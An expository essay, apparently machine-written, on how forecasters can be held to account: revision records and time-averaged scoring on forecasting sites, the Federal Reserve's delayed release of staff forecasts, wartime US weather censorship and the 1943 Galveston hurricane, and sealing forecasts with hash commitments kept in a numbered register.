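Forecasting platforms avoid the argument over whether a changed forecast is a correction or an update by recording every change. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, websites where volunteers forecast public events, let people change a forecast as often as they like while a question is open, but keep the earlier numbers and their dates. A forecaster who moves from 30% to 90% the day before an election therefore can't claim to have said 90% all along.

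The sites also score forecasts over time. One simple method takes the squared error (p − y)² for each day, where p is that day's forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and averages it over the life of the question. Each forecast counts until the forecaster changes it. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.49 for each day at 30% and 0.01 for each day at 90%.

| Forecaster | Score on the last day alone | Average over 100 days |
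|---|---|---|
| Moves to 90% after 20 days | 0.01 | 0.106 |
| Moves to 90% after 90 days | 0.01 | 0.442 |
| Never moves | 0.49 | 0.490 |

Each day's forecast is scored separately, and lower scores are better, so a forecaster who changes late gets very little credit. This is unfair if the decisive news also came late, but everyone else will have missed it too, so Good Judgment Open compares each person with others who answered the same question. Daily scoring also means that a forecaster does best by stating their actual credence each day and gains nothing by revising in small steps to look consistent.

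This stops being true if the question closes as soon as the event happens and the site divides by the number of days it was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and otherwise won't happen during the 100 days. If it happens, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score, and if it doesn't, that forecast makes up only a hundredth. The forecaster's expected score for stating x on the first day is

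0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9x²/100,

which is lowest when x is about 92%, far above the true credence of 10%. The site can remove this incentive by dividing by the 100 scheduled days instead.

Publishing a record of this kind immediately gives an overseer a more complete view of the forecaster than any other rule in this section. An opponent sees the same record and can use its history to guess how the forecaster will revise next. The bettors needed such a history to bet against an unannounced updating rule. This would do little harm to volunteers forecasting foreign elections, but the manufacturer would not want to publish weekly estimates of its chance of losing.

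### Releasing forecasts late

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also keeps a full record but publishes it years later. Before each meeting, the committee that sets interest rates receives a staff report with several economic forecasts, according to Marketplace's *The Fed's Tealbook ponders alternate economic scenarios* (2025). The staff label these forecasts "Restricted FR", and the Fed releases them after five years, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *PDF Data Set from the Board of Governors*. The Fed publishes the committee's minutes after three weeks and its transcripts after five years. Notes on the Crises' *Here Are the 30,000 Pages of Federal Reserve Board Meeting Minutes* (2024) complains that the Fed has no comparable schedule for closed meetings of its Board of Governors.

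The Fed has given two reasons for delaying publication. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1979, it argued that immediately releasing its instructions for buying and selling government bonds would favour large investors who could analyse them quickly, and would make its policy harder and more expensive to carry out. Alan Greenspan, then its chairman, warned Congress in 1993 that Fed policymakers would speak less freely if the public could soon read what they said.

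The first reason can't justify a five-year delay by itself. A forecast of interest rates for the next few quarters is worth a lot to a bond trader today and almost nothing two years from now. Protecting candour can justify a longer delay, because staff who fear embarrassment will still fear it while they and their superiors are in the same jobs. But even a five-year delay may not remove that fear. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared the committee's discussions before and after members learned in 1993 that their transcripts would become public. Less experienced members came better prepared afterwards, but they also challenged their colleagues less.

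The Fed mistakenly put some staff forecasts on its website on 29 June 2015 and announced the error on 24 July, according to Central Banking's *Fed mistakenly releases confidential staff forecasts*. The staff had assumed an average interest rate of 0.35% for the last quarter of that year, which implied a single quarter-point increase. The Fed raised rates once that year, in December. Anyone who found the file in June would have known what the staff expected months before the decision, though not what the committee would decide.

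Releasing forecasts late still lets outsiders judge them. Christina and David Romer (2000) used the released reports to show that the Fed staff had forecast inflation better than commercial forecasters. Late release is much less useful for holding anyone to account, because the Fed chair's four-year term can end before the forecasts come out. The forecasts that Jerome Powell received from the staff as inflation took off in 2021 are due out around the start of 2027, after his second term as chair has ended.

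A weather forecast loses its value much faster than an economic one, and the US Weather Bureau once set its delay accordingly. FOX 5 NY's *How the attack on Pearl Harbor led to ban on US weather* reports that during the Second World War the Bureau stopped displaying its national weather maps in public and mailed them to a restricted list a week late. Researchers still got their records, but an enemy who intercepted a week-old map could not use it to predict the weather.

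### Weather as a military secret

The wartime restrictions on current forecasts went much further. Geelhart's *Censoring the Weather During World War II* describes them using the Weather Bureau's own circulars. The Bureau kept its maps in locked drawers. Its staff told pilots whether they could complete a flight but not what weather to expect. Newspapers could print routine forecasts only for areas within 150 miles, and had to give temperatures in vague terms such as "much cooler".

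The censors restricted radio more tightly because an enemy submarine could pick it up. According to *The war on words* (McDaniel, 1972), a history thesis on the US Office of Censorship, they asked stations to carry no forecasts except in emergencies. One football commentator told listeners that he couldn't see the players, but didn't say whether the cause was rain, snow or fog. For several hours in March 1942, the censors held back news of a tornado that killed 125 people in three southern states.

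The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) gave stations a test: "Is this information of value to the enemy?" If it was, they should not use it. The test leaves out the information's value to the public. A storm warning has some value to a submarine captain and far more to a town in the storm's path, but a broadcaster who applied the test literally would suppress it.

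A hurricane hit Galveston and Houston on 27 July 1943 with almost no warning. The day before, the head of Houston's weather office had asked a reporter not to disturb people with the word "hurricane" and promised plenty of notice if things got worse. On the morning it struck, the official advice still described a tropical storm of minor size. Instruments in the area later recorded gusts of 132 miles an hour. Fincher and Read's *The 1943 "Surprise" Hurricane* reports 19 deaths, including 11 crew members of a dredger that broke up off Galveston and four people from a tugboat. US Deadly Events' *1943 — July 27, Hurricane, Southeastern TX coast* quotes an official 1943 count of 18.

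The evidence suggests that secrecy kept forecasters from learning how strong the hurricane was, not that censors withheld a forecast. Forecasters at the time depended on reports from ships, and ships in the Gulf were keeping radio silence because of German submarines. The storm was also so small that the sun was shining in downtown Houston while it came ashore 60 or 70 miles away.

Secrecy also delayed the information forecasters did have. The Houston office had to clear its reports through New Orleans, so some advisories came out two or three hours late. As the storm reached the city, the office stopped giving out barometer readings, although residents needed them most then and an enemy would have gained little from them. The government had a better case for hiding the damage afterwards, since the storm had stopped production at refineries that made aviation fuel for the Allies.

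Fincher and Read conclude that the government never censored storm advisories again after the July 1943 hurricane. They found few official records and worked mostly from newspapers and survivors' accounts, and the surviving codes support their conclusion only in part. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), issued in December, let stations broadcast emergency warnings that the Weather Bureau had released for broadcast. But McDaniel's account shows that radio already had an exception for emergencies in 1942, so the written rules didn't forbid a hurricane warning that July. The censors first relaxed the radio rules substantially on 18 October 1943, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950). The hurricane may have helped to persuade them, but the war was also going better by then.

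### Sealing a forecast

A forecaster can also keep today's forecast secret and prove later what it was. Scientists once did this with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that the force of a spring grows with its extension. Anagrams are unreliable because the same letters may spell several things. When Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn, Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a message about Mars.

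Computers do this better with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of digits. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a good hash function's output to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same output. The forecaster seals a forecast as follows.

1. Write out the forecast in full, for example "Fire lawsuit, chance of losing at trial, 2 March: 70%".
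2. Have a computer generate a long random string, such as 32 hexadecimal digits (the numerals 0 to 9 and the letters a to f).
3. Join the two and put the result through a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
4. Publish the output, called the hash, somewhere that records the date and that the forecaster can't alter.
5. After the event, publish the forecast and the random string, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the original hash.

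The random string prevents guessing. There are only 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100%, so if the company hashed the sentence alone, a plaintiff who knew or guessed its wording could hash all 101 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Adding a four-digit code would leave only about a million combinations of percentage and string, which a laptop could also try almost at once. With 32 random hexadecimal digits, a machine testing a trillion combinations a second would need about 10²¹ years to try them all.

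The company can also reveal information by when it seals a forecast. If it publishes a new hash the day after it reads the engineers' emails, the plaintiff will suspect that the emails changed the forecast. The company should therefore seal a forecast on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday, whether or not the number has changed. Including a new random string each week makes every hash different, so outsiders can't tell an unchanged forecast from a revised one.

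Sealing forecasts proves nothing about accuracy if the forecaster can choose which ones to open. A fraud could seal 101 forecasts for the same event, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and later open whichever looks best. With ten yes-or-no questions, sealing all 1,024 possible lists of answers guarantees a perfect one. Even a forecaster that makes only one forecast per event can cheat by leaving its failures sealed. Suppose it gives 90% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. Its average squared error is 0.25 over all ten, but appears to be 0.01 if it opens only the seven successes.

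A numbered register prevents forecasters from hiding their failed sealed forecasts. An independent keeper numbers each sealed forecast, records the question and the opening date, and accepts only one forecast per question from each forecaster on each scheduled date. Readers can then see which forecasts were never opened. If the keeper gives an unopened forecast the worst possible squared error, 1, forecasters do better to open even a 90% forecast of an event that didn't happen, which has an error of 0.81. The keeper also has to check identities, or a forecaster could enter under several names and later claim only the successful one.

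The plaintiff learns almost nothing from a sealed forecast before it is opened, unless a court orders the company to reveal the random string. The auditor learns just as little. A string of 64 digits doesn't help it decide in December whether the company has set aside enough money for the lawsuit. After the verdict, the auditor can check whether the directors believed what they said at the time, but investors will already have bought shares based on the accounts. Similarly, a sealed hurricane forecast opened the day after the storm would have shown Galveston what the forecasters knew, but too late for anyone to leave.

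Sealing a forecast doesn't make it honest. The directors can seal 30% when they believe the probability is 70%. They have a reason to seal their real estimate only if someone will score their forecasts over many cases and they care about the score.

The company can send the auditor the forecast and the random string in confidence on the day it publishes the hash, so that the auditor has something to act on. The auditor can check that they match the hash, and the company can't later claim it gave a different figure. But this brings back the risk of a leak, and the random string would make a leak more damaging. The company may be able to dispute that an ordinary leaked letter is genuine, but a plaintiff who also obtains the random string can prove exactly what the company sealed.
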